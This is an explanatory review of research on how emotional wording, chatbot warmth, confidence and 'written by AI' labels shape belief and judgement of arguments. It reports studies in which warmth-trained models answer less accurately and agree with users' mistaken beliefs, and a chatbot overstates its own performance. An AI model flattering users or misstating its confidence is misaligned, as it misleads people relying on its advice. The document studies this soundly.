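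Emotional wording can also be a sign that someone is trying to persuade. *Persuasion, Emotion, and Language* reports that people who are trying to persuade others spontaneously choose more emotional words. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Use Emotion to Persuade, Even When It Could Backfire*, they did so even while trying to remember an eight-digit number, and even when their audience was "rational" thinkers. A reader of a gushing product review can therefore reasonably suspect that its writer was trying to sell the product.

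This distrust may not extend beyond the speaker. Neuroscience News' *Stoic Arguments Change More Minds Than Emotional Pleas* covers six experiments with nearly 6,400 people by the political scientists Talbot Andrews, Lauren Olson and Yanna Krupnikov. Participants saw posts, texts and news reports in which people expressed fear or sadness about climate change. They found these less authentic and less appropriate than neutral versions, even when they agreed with the speaker. But they were no less worried about climate change afterwards, so the headline overstates the results.

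AI may make emotional wording a less reliable warning sign. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared human and AI revisions of essays. Human editors changed the density of emotional words by less than 5% for most emotions, while AI models increased positive wording by 37% to 54% and words related to trust by 17% to 53%. If a model does this to well-supported and badly supported essays alike, readers should ignore the extra emotion. Readers who still distrust it might unfairly doubt a sound essay that a chatbot revised. However, the experiments by Phillips and colleagues tested only negative wording, so it isn't clear whether readers would react the same way to positive wording from AI.

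### How convincing people find emotional arguments

Emotional wording seems to matter less when people judge arguments, which give reasons, than when they judge headlines. A headline usually gives no reasons, so its wording is one of the few things a reader can go by. In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) used GPT-4o to change the emotional intensity of English and German arguments while keeping their content. Crowdworkers rated the versions' similarity at 4.5 out of 5, so the rewriting mostly preserved the content.

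Chen and Eger compared emotional and calmer versions of arguments indirectly. They avoided showing people two versions of the same argument because people might then answer according to their theories about whether emotion ought to matter. They started with 250 pairs of arguments, each with one emotional and one unemotional argument for the same side of an issue. GPT-4o then wrote a calmer version of the emotional argument and a more emotional version of the calm one. Five people judged which argument in each pair was more convincing, and the researchers checked whether the ranking changed when one or both of the rewritten versions replaced the originals.

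The order stayed the same in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the source of the arguments. In parliamentary debates, emotion helped an argument about 8 percentage points more often than it hurt. In arguments from online debate sites, it helped and hurt equally often. In a set of German arguments about health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that those topics call for more factual evidence.

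An argument can become somewhat less convincing and still rank above the other in its pair, so an unchanged order doesn't mean that convincingness stayed the same. Changes in order are also hard to interpret, because people may answer differently when they see much the same pair twice, and the experiment didn't measure how often this happens. All five judges agreed on at most 16% of pairs, so such inconsistency was probably common.

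The scoring makes this wavering look like an effect of emotion. When judges later changed their ranking, the change counted as a sign that emotion had helped if they had first preferred the emotional argument, and that it had hurt if they had first preferred the calm one. Random changes would therefore make emotion look helpful wherever judges had started out preferring the emotional arguments, and harmful wherever they hadn't. This could partly explain the differences between the parliamentary debates and the German arguments. The finding that emotion often makes little difference is more reliable than the finding about when it helps.

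Chen and Eger also gave the task to 11 AI models, whose judgements resembled people's on average but predicted individual judgements poorly. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) found in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* that models give emotional appeals less weight than humans do.

### Emotional wording and spotting fallacies

Emotional language might make the flaw in an argument harder for readers to spot without making the argument more convincing. Chen, Greschner and colleagues tested this with 200 short fallacious arguments from educational websites, covering five types of fallacy, such as circular reasoning and generalising from too few cases. Four AI models produced 800 emotional versions, each by replacing neutral words with loaded ones, adding a sentence of vivid imagery, or adding a personal story. Three people rated each of the 1,000 arguments. They chose one of the five fallacies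 or "none", said which emotion they felt most strongly, and scored how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5.

Raters classed about 91% of the original arguments as fallacious, compared with about 86% of the emotional versions. They were also worse at naming the right fallacy in the emotional versions. Their F1 score, which combines how many cases of each fallacy they found with how often they were right when they named it, was 14.5% lower in relative terms.

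| | Original | Vivid imagery | Loaded words | Personal story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score for naming the fallacy | 0.563 | 0.505 | 0.473 | 0.468 |
| Convincingness (standard deviations from the average) | −0.031 | 0.012 | −0.072 | 0.096 |

Convincingness rose by only 0.04 standard deviations on average. Raters were worse at naming the fallacy in versions with loaded words, but they found those versions slightly less convincing than the originals. Evidently, people can find an argument unconvincing without identifying its flaw. Most of these arguments were very weak to begin with, and 59% of all ratings were the lowest possible.

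Some of the raters' apparent mistakes may have been correct judgments, because the models sometimes changed an argument's reasoning when they made it more emotional. In an earlier check, the models preserved the original reasoning in only 89% of cases. Chen and colleagues then dropped the worst-performing models and method, so the final figure was probably higher, but their own examples show how the problem arises. One original argument was that paranormal activity is real because the speaker had experienced it, which is circular. The emotional version added that the speaker's friends had captured "compelling evidence" in a haunted hotel. This is a new premise, though a dubious one, so a rater could reasonably have stopped calling the argument circular. In another example, a model rewrote a claim about people who "don't like" K-pop to say that they "hate" it, which changes the claim.

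The set also contained no sound arguments, so the experiment couldn't measure how well raters told good arguments from bad ones. Raters accepted about 14% of the bad arguments as free of fallacies instead of 9%, but their acceptance of good arguments might have risen just as much.

The emotions that raters said they felt were more strongly associated with their performance. Their F1 score was 0.528 when they felt enjoyment, 0.437 when they felt nothing, 0.337 when they felt sadness and 0.283 when they felt fear. Compared with feeling nothing, the difference for fear was statistically significant, the difference for sadness narrowly missed significance, and the difference for enjoyment could easily be due to chance. Yet raters found arguments more convincing when they felt enjoyment, sadness or fear, by around 0.3 standard deviations, and less convincing when they felt anger or disgust. Chen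 and colleagues suggest that enjoyment may make people more open to an argument while they still see its flaws, whereas fear and sadness may stop them from seeing the flaws.

The experiment can't show that emotions caused raters to accept flawed arguments, because it didn't randomly assign the emotions. A rater who misses the flaw in an argument that some food causes cancer has more reason to be afraid than one who spots it, so the mistake could have caused the fear rather than the reverse. Some of the enjoyment might have been amusement at silly arguments, but that wouldn't explain why raters were more convinced by the arguments they enjoyed.

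### Whether the doubt lasts

All these experiments measured people's immediate reactions. *The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters* (Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Communication Research*) also examines how belief changes over time. Petrova (2025), in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, describes its five experiments with Chinese participants. In the first, 503 people rated headlines such as "Smoking may bring lower back pain", with or without an opening like "Shocking!" People believed the headlines with these openings less. When they rated plain versions of the same headlines 54 days later, their belief in the ones that had originally carried the openings had risen.

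The same pattern appeared after two weeks in the other experiments, including when people had read a whole article and when they rated related claims that weren't in the headline. The early doubt and the later recovery were both medium-sized effects.

Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* explains that people first see a persuasive message and then a reason to discount it, such as a warning label. They gradually stop associating the two in memory, and the message regains its influence. Here, "Shocking!" would be the reason to discount the message, although it comes before the message, not after it.

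In the fourth experiment, the researchers reminded some people of the original headline, including its sensational opening, and their belief still recovered, so forgetting the word "Shocking!" can't be the whole explanation. The headline may just have become familiar. In *You won't believe it!*, Béna, Rouard and Corneille (2023) showed 241 people trivia statements, some written as clickbait, and later asked whether plain versions were true. People were more likely to call a statement true if they had seen it before, though the increase was smaller if they had seen it as clickbait. In a second experiment with 291 people, repetition raised truth ratings even when it was obvious that the earlier statement had been clickbait.

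The results Petrova describes show that the penalty for sensational wording wears off. They don't show that people end up believing a sensational headline more than a plain one, although her article's title suggests this. In Béna and colleagues' first experiment, earlier exposure to the plain version of a claim still increased belief in it more than earlier exposure to the sensational version did. Zhou and colleagues used only true claims, for ethical reasons, so their participants' beliefs became more accurate as the doubt faded. Belief in a false claim would probably recover in the same way, since the process doesn't seem to depend on whether the claim is true, but their experiments didn't test this.

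For the poor sleeper, this would mean that an overwrought message is least effective when they first read it.

### Belief, convincingness and reasoning

Emotional wording lowered belief in headlines, made little difference to how convincing arguments seemed, and made fallacies harder to name. These findings are compatible because the tasks differed. Readers deciding whether a headline is true can use emotional wording as a clue to what sort of source wrote it. Readers naming a fallacy have to work out how the premises relate to the conclusion, and loaded words can make this harder. Readers rating convincingness may do some of both, so the two effects could partly cancel out. This last suggestion is speculative because no experiment here measured all three responses to the same messages.

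The headline experiments also tested how well readers discerned truth, rather than justification. A headline that gives no reasons is equally unsupported whether it is true or false, so readers had to judge it by what they already knew and how it sounded. Emotional wording could make the poor sleeper warier of a chatbot without helping them see that a trial of 400 people is better evidence than Dana's story. Testing whether it affects that judgment would require varying the emotional wording and the quality of the evidence separately, but Phillips and colleagues varied only the wording and the truth of the claim.

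## Enthusiasm, warmth and confidence in how AI speaks

Besides using emotional wording, a chatbot can sound enthusiastic, warm or confident, and people tend to lump these together as "friendliness" or "charm". Enthusiasm is energy about the content, warmth is a friendly, empathetic manner towards the reader, and confidence is expressed certainty. The table gives the same advice about the invented sleep supplement in plain, enthusiastic, warm and confident styles.

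| Style | Advice |
|---|---|
| Plain | "This supplement may help you sleep." |
| Enthusiastic | "Ooh, this is a great one! This supplement may help you sleep!" |
| Warm | "I'm so sorry your nights have been rough. This supplement may help you sleep." |
| Confident | "This supplement will definitely help you sleep." |

The enthusiastic and warm versions make the same claim about sleep as the plain one, so they need the same support. The confident version claims more because it replaces "may" with "will definitely", which changes what Toulmin calls the qualifier. A trial of 400 poor sleepers would justify "may", and even "probably", but no single trial could justify "definitely". A chatbot can therefore turn a justified claim into an unjustified one by sounding surer without having more evidence.

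Enthusiasm, warmth and confidence don't have to go together. A nurse giving bad news can be warm without being enthusiastic, and a brusque surgeon can be very confident without being warm. Experimenters often vary more than one of them at once, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### What a speaker's style reveals

A human speaker's enthusiasm, warmth and confidence each carry some information. People who sound sure usually have better grounds than people who hesitate, partly because being confidently wrong too often damages their reputation. Listeners use this cue. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites research in which people were more likely to ask for advice when they trusted its quality, and they based that trust partly on how confident the adviser seemed.

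Enthusiasm is weaker evidence. If a friend who rarely praises anything raves about a sleep supplement, they have probably slept well while taking it. Their praise is sincere, but it is only one more testimonial. A salesperson who raves about everything in the shop gives the listener no evidence about any particular product.

Warmth mainly concerns intentions. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as how far its outputs lead users to infer that it means well. A person who means well is less likely to lie, but may still lack knowledge of the subject.

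All these inferences are less reliable for a chatbot, because its developer used training and standing instructions to set one style for millions of conversations on every subject. If the chatbot calls every supplement "a great one", its enthusiasm is as uninformative as the salesperson's. Its confidence can be uninformative too. Mahmud Omar, a medical researcher quoted in Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*, points out that an unsure doctor will hesitate or order another test, whereas a language model gives wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

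### The Dr Fox lecture

*Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* (Kurtz, 2014) describes the best-known experiment on enthusiastic speakers, which Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published in 1973. They introduced an actor as "Dr. Fox", a world expert, and he gave a funny, engaging and nonsensical lecture on game theory and the education of physicians. His audiences, which included psychiatrists, psychologists and educational administrators, rated him extremely highly, and nine people said they had read his publications. The researchers concluded that students' satisfaction might be little more than an illusion of having learned.

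The experiment had no comparison group in which a dull speaker gave the same lecture or Dr Fox gave a sensible one, so the high ratings might have had little to do with his expressive delivery. The audience could have been deferring to a world expert, or just ticking "yes" on a questionnaire that offered only "yes" and "no".

Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad tested some of these explanations in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014). They showed the original film to several groups of university students and tried removing the grand introduction, using six-point scales, reversing the wording of the questions and warning students about the tendency to agree. They even showed it to graduate students who had studied game theory. Every group still rated Dr Fox favourably. But when Peer and Babad also asked whether students had learned anything, almost all said no.

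So the students liked the lecture without being fooled by it. A questionnaire that measures only whether people like a speaker can't show whether they think the speaker said anything of substance. The ratings that developers use to train chatbots could have the same weakness.

This does not show that audiences generally see through charm, because Dr Fox's lecture had practically no content, which is easier to notice than a weak warrant. Dana's story does have content, so a reader could learn something true about Dana and still overrate the story as evidence about the supplement. The new question may also have prompted some students to consider for the first time whether they had learned anything.

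The study's reputation rests partly on citations by people who hadn't watched its film. According to Kurtz, the researcher Mikhail Simkin wrote to 70 authors who had cited the 1973 article. Of the 48 who replied, five had watched the film. Babad admitted that he too had cited the article before watching the film, and said that seeing it changed his opinion of the research.

### Enthusiasm and learning

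*A dissociation between engagement and learning* (Motz, de Leeuw and colleagues, 2017) reviews other studies that varied how expressive a teacher was and then tested what the students had learned. In the earliest experiment, by Mastin, a teacher gave an enthusiastic lesson on one ancient civilisation and an indifferent lesson on another, and 19 of 20 classes remembered more from the enthusiastic one. Later results were mixed. Many of the studies didn't randomly assign students, or also gave the groups taught enthusiastically more interaction with the teacher. The experiments with careful random assignment found little or no effect on learning.

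Motz and colleagues then ran two experiments in which students studied 36 Indonesian words and took a test about a week later. An instructor on video explained the task either enthusiastically or neutrally. In the larger experiment, with 199 students, students rated the enthusiastic instructor 3.5 out of 4 for enthusiasm and the neutral one 2.8, so they did notice the difference. Enthusiasm helped them remember an estimated 1.6 more words, but the plausible range ran from 1.5 fewer to 5.4 more. Spacing out the repetitions of each word, a well-established study technique, helped them remember about 7 more.

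Enthusiastic instructions made students more willing to answer, so they left fewer questions blank, but their knowledge did not detectably improve. This resembles people becoming readier to accept claims without becoming better at judging them. The resemblance is loose, because the instructor was enthusiastic about the task and wasn't trying to persuade the students.

Dr Fox and these instructors were also human speakers on film, with voices, faces and gestures, while a chatbot's text has only words and punctuation. No experiment here varied enthusiasm alone in AI-written text, so its effect on belief in unsupported claims is largely guesswork. Readers might respond to a chatbot's enthusiasm as they would to a friend's, or they might take it as a sales pitch, much as "Shocking!" initially put people off a headline. Showing the four calm and enthusiastic supplement messages to real readers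 would test this directly.

### A chatty health assistant that gave false advice

There is more evidence on conversational style. In *Chat but Verify*, a preregistered experiment in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people try an AI health assistant that gave them false information. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) quotes one of the false claims, that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

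Participants thought they were helping to test a new product. Half of the design used a conversational version of the assistant which, according to Digital Trends, remembered details, made small talk and typed its answers gradually. The other half used a flat version that gave instant, impersonal replies. The Russian newspaper Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026) adds that the dialogue was scripted in advance, so the assistant's claims did not depend on what participants asked.

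People trusted the conversational version more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanistic, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. According to Век, the chatty style did not make people think the assistant was more accurate or objective, so it seems to have raised trust only by removing a reason for distrust.

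Whether a machine can detect emotions has almost no bearing on whether ginger beats chemotherapy, so it was a poor reason either to trust or to distrust the claim. If the assistant had given sound advice, a chatty style that overcame this distrust would have made people's judgements more accurate. Because all the claims tested were false, the experiment can't show whether conversational style made people worse at telling true claims from false ones or just readier to accept whatever the assistant told them.

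The evidence for the proposed explanation is also weaker than the evidence for the effect. Liao and Sundar randomly assigned the assistant's style but not people's assumptions about machines, so someone who trusts an assistant for another reason may then see it as less mechanical. The conversational version also combined several features, including small talk, which is a sign of warmth, and remembering what someone said earlier, which is arguably a sign of competence.

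The experiment also varied whether people could check the information. One group had no way to check. Another saw only a cue. McVerry describes it as a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, while Век describes it as a button that didn't work. A third group had to click a button to check the claims before continuing, and a fourth could choose whether to click it.

The cue alone barely affected trust. People who checked found the information much less credible and trusted the assistant less. The better evidence comes from the group that had to check, because those who chose to check may already have been more suspicious. The result is desirable, since people presumably learned from the check that the evidence didn't support the claims. It shows that a chatty manner doesn't make people ignore a correction.

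Given the choice, 61 of 122 people checked, although checking took only one click. This is far more than in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, where people inspected a citation for about one answer in ten. The difference is probably because this assistant put the choice directly in front of them. Warnings may not increase checking much. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, found that cues to verify didn't make people more likely to do so.

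### When a polite chatbot helped

An experiment on politeness seems to contradict the health-assistant study. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave 196 students a difficult 30-question multiple-choice quiz. Some worked alone and got 39% right. Others first read a chatbot's answer to each question, which was right on 21 questions and wrong on nine. They got 68% right with a neutral chatbot and 69% with a polite one.

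Pak and colleagues report that students accepted 64% of the neutral chatbot's right answers and 25% of its wrong ones, compared with 62% and 20% for the polite chatbot. They conclude that politeness made students slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones and also made them more cautious.

These percentages don't fit the quiz scores. A student who accepted 62% of the chatbot's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones could get at most 67% of the quiz right, even if they answered correctly every time they rejected a wrong answer, but the polite group averaged 69%. The percentages do fit if they are shares of all 30 questions instead of the 21 right answers and the nine wrong ones. The table compares the two readings, using the same formulas for discernment (d') and readiness to accept (c) as before.

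| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, as reported | 64% | 25% | 1.03 | 0.16 |
| Polite, as reported | 62% | 20% | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| Neutral, recalculated | 91% | 83% | 0.40 | −1.17 |
| Polite, recalculated | 89% | 67% | 0.77 | −0.82 |

The polite chatbot misled people less on either reading. But the recalculated figures are much more alarming, because they imply that students accepted most of the wrong answers. They also suggest that politeness helped more than Pak and colleagues thought.

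Politeness itself probably wasn't responsible. The researchers had a chatbot produce the polite answers by adding two politeness markers, and their sample instructions also asked for text that was "less conversational and more like an encyclopedia entry". One result began "With respect, Julia Morgan" and then said that she designed Hearst Castle. The polite version of the wrong answer credited an invented immigrant called Giancarlo Fabbroni and ended by saying that his role "warrants polite further inquiry". That phrase is odd in an encyclopedia entry, and it gives readers a reason to doubt the claim.

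Students with the polite chatbot found the quiz more mentally demanding, which suggests that the wording made them read more closely. Pak and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, and acknowledge that a polite AI might have seemed novel. They had started from the idea that a neutral tone can seem slightly rude and so make people less confident in their own knowledge, but the two groups rated their own knowledge about equally.

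The two experiments therefore varied different things. Liao and Sundar's friendlier assistant was chattier than its alternative, while Pak and colleagues' polite chatbot may have been less chatty than its alternative. If so, people in both experiments trusted the more conversational version more. Pak's students also learned immediately whether each of their answers was right, so they could soon tell that their chatbot made mistakes. Participants in the health experiment had one conversation and no such feedback.

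### How confident an AI seems

People judge how confident a speaker is even when the speaker doesn't say. In *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming report seven preregistered experiments in which participants saw decisions made by humans or AI systems and judged how confident the decision-maker was. They judged the AI to be more confident even when its behaviour was identical to the human's. The difference appeared for visual tasks and general knowledge, but was smaller for recognising emotions, a more subjective task.

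Colombatto and Fleming call this an illusion, which may be a little harsh. They also found that it depended on people's beliefs about what the AI could do, and such beliefs can be reasonable. If a grandmaster and a beginner make the same chess move equally quickly, most people would assume the grandmaster is surer of it. But it would be a mistake to treat the AI's apparent confidence as further evidence that it is right. The observer inferred that confidence from a belief that the AI is accurate, so this would count the same belief twice.

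Speed also affects these judgements. According to Digital Citizen's *People may trust AI too much because it sounds confident*, people took fast answers as a sign of confidence in both humans and AI. This makes sense for humans, who usually need less time when they know the answer. But a chatbot's speed depends largely on the length of its answer and the hardware it runs on, and a developer can adjust the delay without improving the answer. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* covers a study suggesting that people may instead associate longer waits with higher quality, perhaps because a pause suggests careful thought. Both findings could be true, since an answer can seem confident without seeming careful.

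An AI could instead state how sure it is, but that helps only if its stated confidence is accurate. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a test in which Google's Gemini had to identify sketches in a drawing game. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, and got fewer than one right on average. Afterwards, it estimated that it had got more than 14 right. This was an older model, and one drawing game is weak evidence of how well current models judge their own medical advice, but the result shows how far a model's stated confidence can exceed its performance.

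*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, discusses confidence scores, which researchers have proposed to help users decide when to rely on an AI. A score is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers labelled "90% sure" are right. Such a score would be evidence that an answer is right. If a well-calibrated chatbot were 90% sure that the supplement worked, a poor sleeper could reasonably believe it even if the only reason it gave was Dana's story. They would be relying on the chatbot's record instead of its argument, and would need to know that record, because a poorly calibrated chatbot can also label an answer "90% sure".

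An authoritative style can mislead AI models too. Omar and colleagues tested 20 models on false medical claims, and Live Science reports that the models accepted about 9% of the claims when they were written in casual language and 46% when they were written in formal clinical language. A chatbot that accepts a false claim because a document sounds medical may then repeat it to a user just as confidently.

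### When warmth changes the claims

Style can affect which claims a chatbot makes, as well as how people receive them. Ibrahim and colleagues took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to sound warmer without changing their meaning. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each model's answers before and after this training on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

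In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with increases of 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 for trivia. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase was below 10 for all four kinds of question. When asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack, most models answer that the claim is a hoax. In an example from the paper, a warmer model's answer described coughing as "an interesting response" that could sometimes provide relief.

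Further tests make warmth a likely cause of the errors. Apart from the smallest, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training hadn't made them generally less capable. They gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect to 7 points. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same conversations, errors stayed about the same or fell. Merely instructing models to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

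The researchers suggest that models may have learned the connection from people, who often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings. Human raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training. Neither explanation means the trade-off is inevitable, and training on examples of warm but honest disagreement might avoid it. The five models are fairly old, and companies may use more careful methods for their own products.

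If warm models do make more mistakes, warmth is weak evidence against what they say. Suppose a plain model answers 88% of questions correctly and its warm version 81%. A reader who learns they are using the warm version should trust it slightly less, but Liao and Sundar's participants trusted the more conversational assistant more. A warm chatbot could therefore be wrong more often and believed more, although neither study measured both accuracy and trust.

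The gap in errors between warm and original models also depended on what users wrote. It was 6.8 points for questions with no emotional remark or mistaken belief, 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 12.1 points when the user combined an emotional remark with a mistaken belief. A warm chatbot may therefore be especially likely to agree with someone who says that they feel awful and that a supplement will fix everything.

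## How source labels and prior opinions affect judgements of an argument

How the poor sleeper judges a message also depends on who they think wrote it and what they already believed about supplements. Readers may learn about the author from a source label, such as "written by AI". The author's identity and the reader's prior opinion can reasonably change how strongly the reader believes a claim, but they don't change how well the stated reasons support it.

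### When it is reasonable to consider the source

Suppose two readers see the calm message about the trial of 400 poor sleepers. One reader's copy is labelled "written by a sleep doctor" and the other's "written by AI". Neither can look the trial up, so they have to trust the author that it happened. Both start with a 0.30 probability that the supplement works. As calculated earlier, a real trial would raise that to 0.93, while an invented trial would leave it unchanged.

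| | "Written by a sleep doctor" | "Written by AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the trial is real, in the reader's view | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Belief that the supplement works | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Belief once the reader knows the trial is real | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The gap between 0.90 and 0.68 is reasonable if the readers are right about how often doctors and chatbots invent trials. Once both know that the trial took place as described, the label no longer matters and they should agree.

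Dana's story is different because hardly anyone would doubt that Dana slept well. Its flaw is that it generalises from one person to everyone. Readers can see this for themselves, and attributing the argument to a doctor doesn't make the generalisation sound. Someone might still sensibly take the supplement because a doctor recommends it, but they would be relying on the doctor's judgement, not on Dana's experience.

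An experimenter testing whether people use a source label illegitimately should ask them to judge the argument's reasoning, as well as whether they believe its conclusion.

### Fallacies under a human label

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 American adults to rate, from 1 to 5, the logical accuracy of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. In one, the writer argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see all the comments under one of four labels or with no label. Whatever the label, people had written all the comments with AI assistance.

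| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

The gap between people's ratings of sound and fallacious comments measures how well they tell good reasoning from bad. People who thought a human had written the comments rated the fallacious ones almost a point higher than people who saw no label did. They didn't rate the sound comments any higher, so the human label made them worse at telling the two apart rather than more generous overall.

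The AI label didn't make readers more discerning. They rated fallacious comments slightly higher with the AI label than with no label, but the difference could easily be chance. They were less strict when they thought a human had written the comment.

This leniency is hard to justify, because the question was about the reasoning, and spotting these fallacies required little outside knowledge. The comments didn't include the better reasons that readers might charitably assume a clumsy human writer, but not a machine, has in mind. People in the two groups with mainly human authorship also finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28, which Nahar and colleagues take as a sign of less careful reading.

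A short label shrank the gap by about 70%, far more than other experiments on labels would lead one to expect. People also treated unlabelled comments like AI ones, which is odd because most would presumably expect a news comment to come from a person. The direction of the effect may well hold up, but a replication is needed to check its size.

Three AI models rated the same comments under the same labels. The gap ranged from 0.65 to 0.80 for GPT-5.2, 1.17 to 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. No model's ratings of the fallacious comments differed significantly across labels. The models' ratings varied less with the label than people's did, but the models were not necessarily better judges, since people who saw no label had a wider gap than any of them.

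People were relatively lenient towards false dilemmas and hasty generalisations (the fallacy in Dana's story), while the models were relatively lenient towards appeals to tradition and to nature. A model's second opinion might therefore be useful on Dana's story, but poor on the argument that the supplement must be good for you because it is herbal.

### Labels that lower opinions of good and bad arguments alike

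Other experiments have found that mentioning AI makes people more sceptical without affecting how they weigh the evidence. Karabelnicoff and Madsen, in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, showed office workers emails from an imaginary London marketing agency, in which one employee asked another for advice. Humans wrote all the emails, but half the participants saw them signed off with "(Edited by ChatGPT)". The adviser was either reliable or unreliable, and supported the advice with either solid evidence or a personal opinion. Participants judged how likely the first employee was to follow the advice, from 0 to 100, before and after reading each exchange.

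The analysis covered 232 of the 308 people recruited. Eight of those left out had started with complete certainty.

| | Effect on the change in belief |
|---|---|
| Reliable adviser instead of an unreliable one | +20.9 points |
| Strong argument instead of a weak one | +18.7 points |
| "Edited by ChatGPT" instead of no label | −7.2 points |

The label made the advice less persuasive overall, but it didn't detectably change how much weight people gave to the adviser's reliability or the quality of the argument.

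Karabelnicoff and Madsen compared these judgements with a Bayesian model's predictions, which accounted for 86% of the variation with the label and 87% without it. The model's figures for reliability and argument strength came from ratings by 70 people in a pilot study. As with the arguments about Hitler's policies, a close fit to people's ratings doesn't show that those ratings were right.

It is less clear that the label's own effect was sensible. If participants took the label to mean that the adviser was less reliable, it should have weakened strong arguments more than weak ones, as the formula for unreliable sources predicts. The adviser's actual reliability interacted with argument quality in this way, but the label didn't detectably do so. Participants may just have disliked the label, but its effect was only a third as large as reliability's, so any interaction would also have been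 smaller and harder to detect. They were also predicting how a colleague would react, so they may have been reporting how they thought other people feel about ChatGPT.

A German study found a similar penalty for health information. In *ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?*, Beckmann, Link and Bachl first asked 294 people to rate eight unlabelled arguments for flu vaccination, four from an early version of ChatGPT and four from German health institutions. People rated the institutions' arguments as stronger and more correct overall, so some of their preference for experts was not caused by labels.

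The researchers then showed 1,029 other people one of the institutions' arguments. They attributed it to ChatGPT, to Germany's Standing Committee on Vaccination, or to the committee with help from ChatGPT, or gave it no label. Compared with the ChatGPT label, people rated the argument's strength 0.40 points higher on a five-point scale when it was attributed to the committee alone, and 0.22 points higher when it had no label. They rated it 0.25 points lower when the label named both the committee and ChatGPT than when it named only the committee. For correctness, the paper reports a difference of 0.40 between the committee and no label, between no label and ChatGPT, and between the committee and ChatGPT. This must be a mistake, because the first two differences would add up to 0.80 between the committee and ChatGPT.

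The labels accounted for about 5% of the variation in ratings of correctness and 2% of the variation in ratings of strength. It is roughly reasonable for labels to affect correctness more, because most readers have to take a vaccine's effects on trust, and an expert committee is a good source. The committee's name raised ratings more among people who trusted the committee. The researchers left out 130 people who couldn't correctly identify the source, so the effect on casual readers is probably smaller. The experiment used only one argument, which was a good one, so it couldn't test whether any label helped people tell strong arguments from weak ones.

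Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, separated the effects of source labels and writing style. They gave 285 Americans advice with the same facts, figures and core reasoning, written in the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner or an online forum. Without labels, people preferred the planner's style to the AI's on eight of ten measures. Correct labels added little to this preference, but false labels had a larger effect. When AI-style advice was falsely labelled as human, people rated its overall quality 0.42 standard deviations higher.

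Differences between the styles were clearest under an AI label, and Kapadia and colleagues suggest that the label may heighten scrutiny. But the styles conveyed the same facts and core reasoning, so participants who read more closely were mostly noticing differences in presentation rather than in how well the claims were supported.

### Whether an AI label makes a message less persuasive

Most of these experiments measured people's impressions of a message, which a label can lower without making the message less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a study in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. It also covers studies in which people disliked AI-labelled vaccine messages or judged AI-labelled arguments less persuasive than identical ones with a human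 label.

In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues measured the opinions of 1,601 Americans before and after they read an AI-written message about one of four policy issues, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). The message moved opinion by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. People told that an expert AI model wrote the message moved 1.0 points less than people told that a human expert wrote it, and 0.1 points more than people who saw no label. Neither difference was statistically significant, although most people believed the labels. The labels also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was.

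The confidence intervals are consistent with an AI label reducing persuasion by up to about 3 points compared with a human label, or about 2 points compared with no label. Older people reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. The word "expert" may also have made the AI label more persuasive, because a plain "AI-generated" label does not imply expertise.

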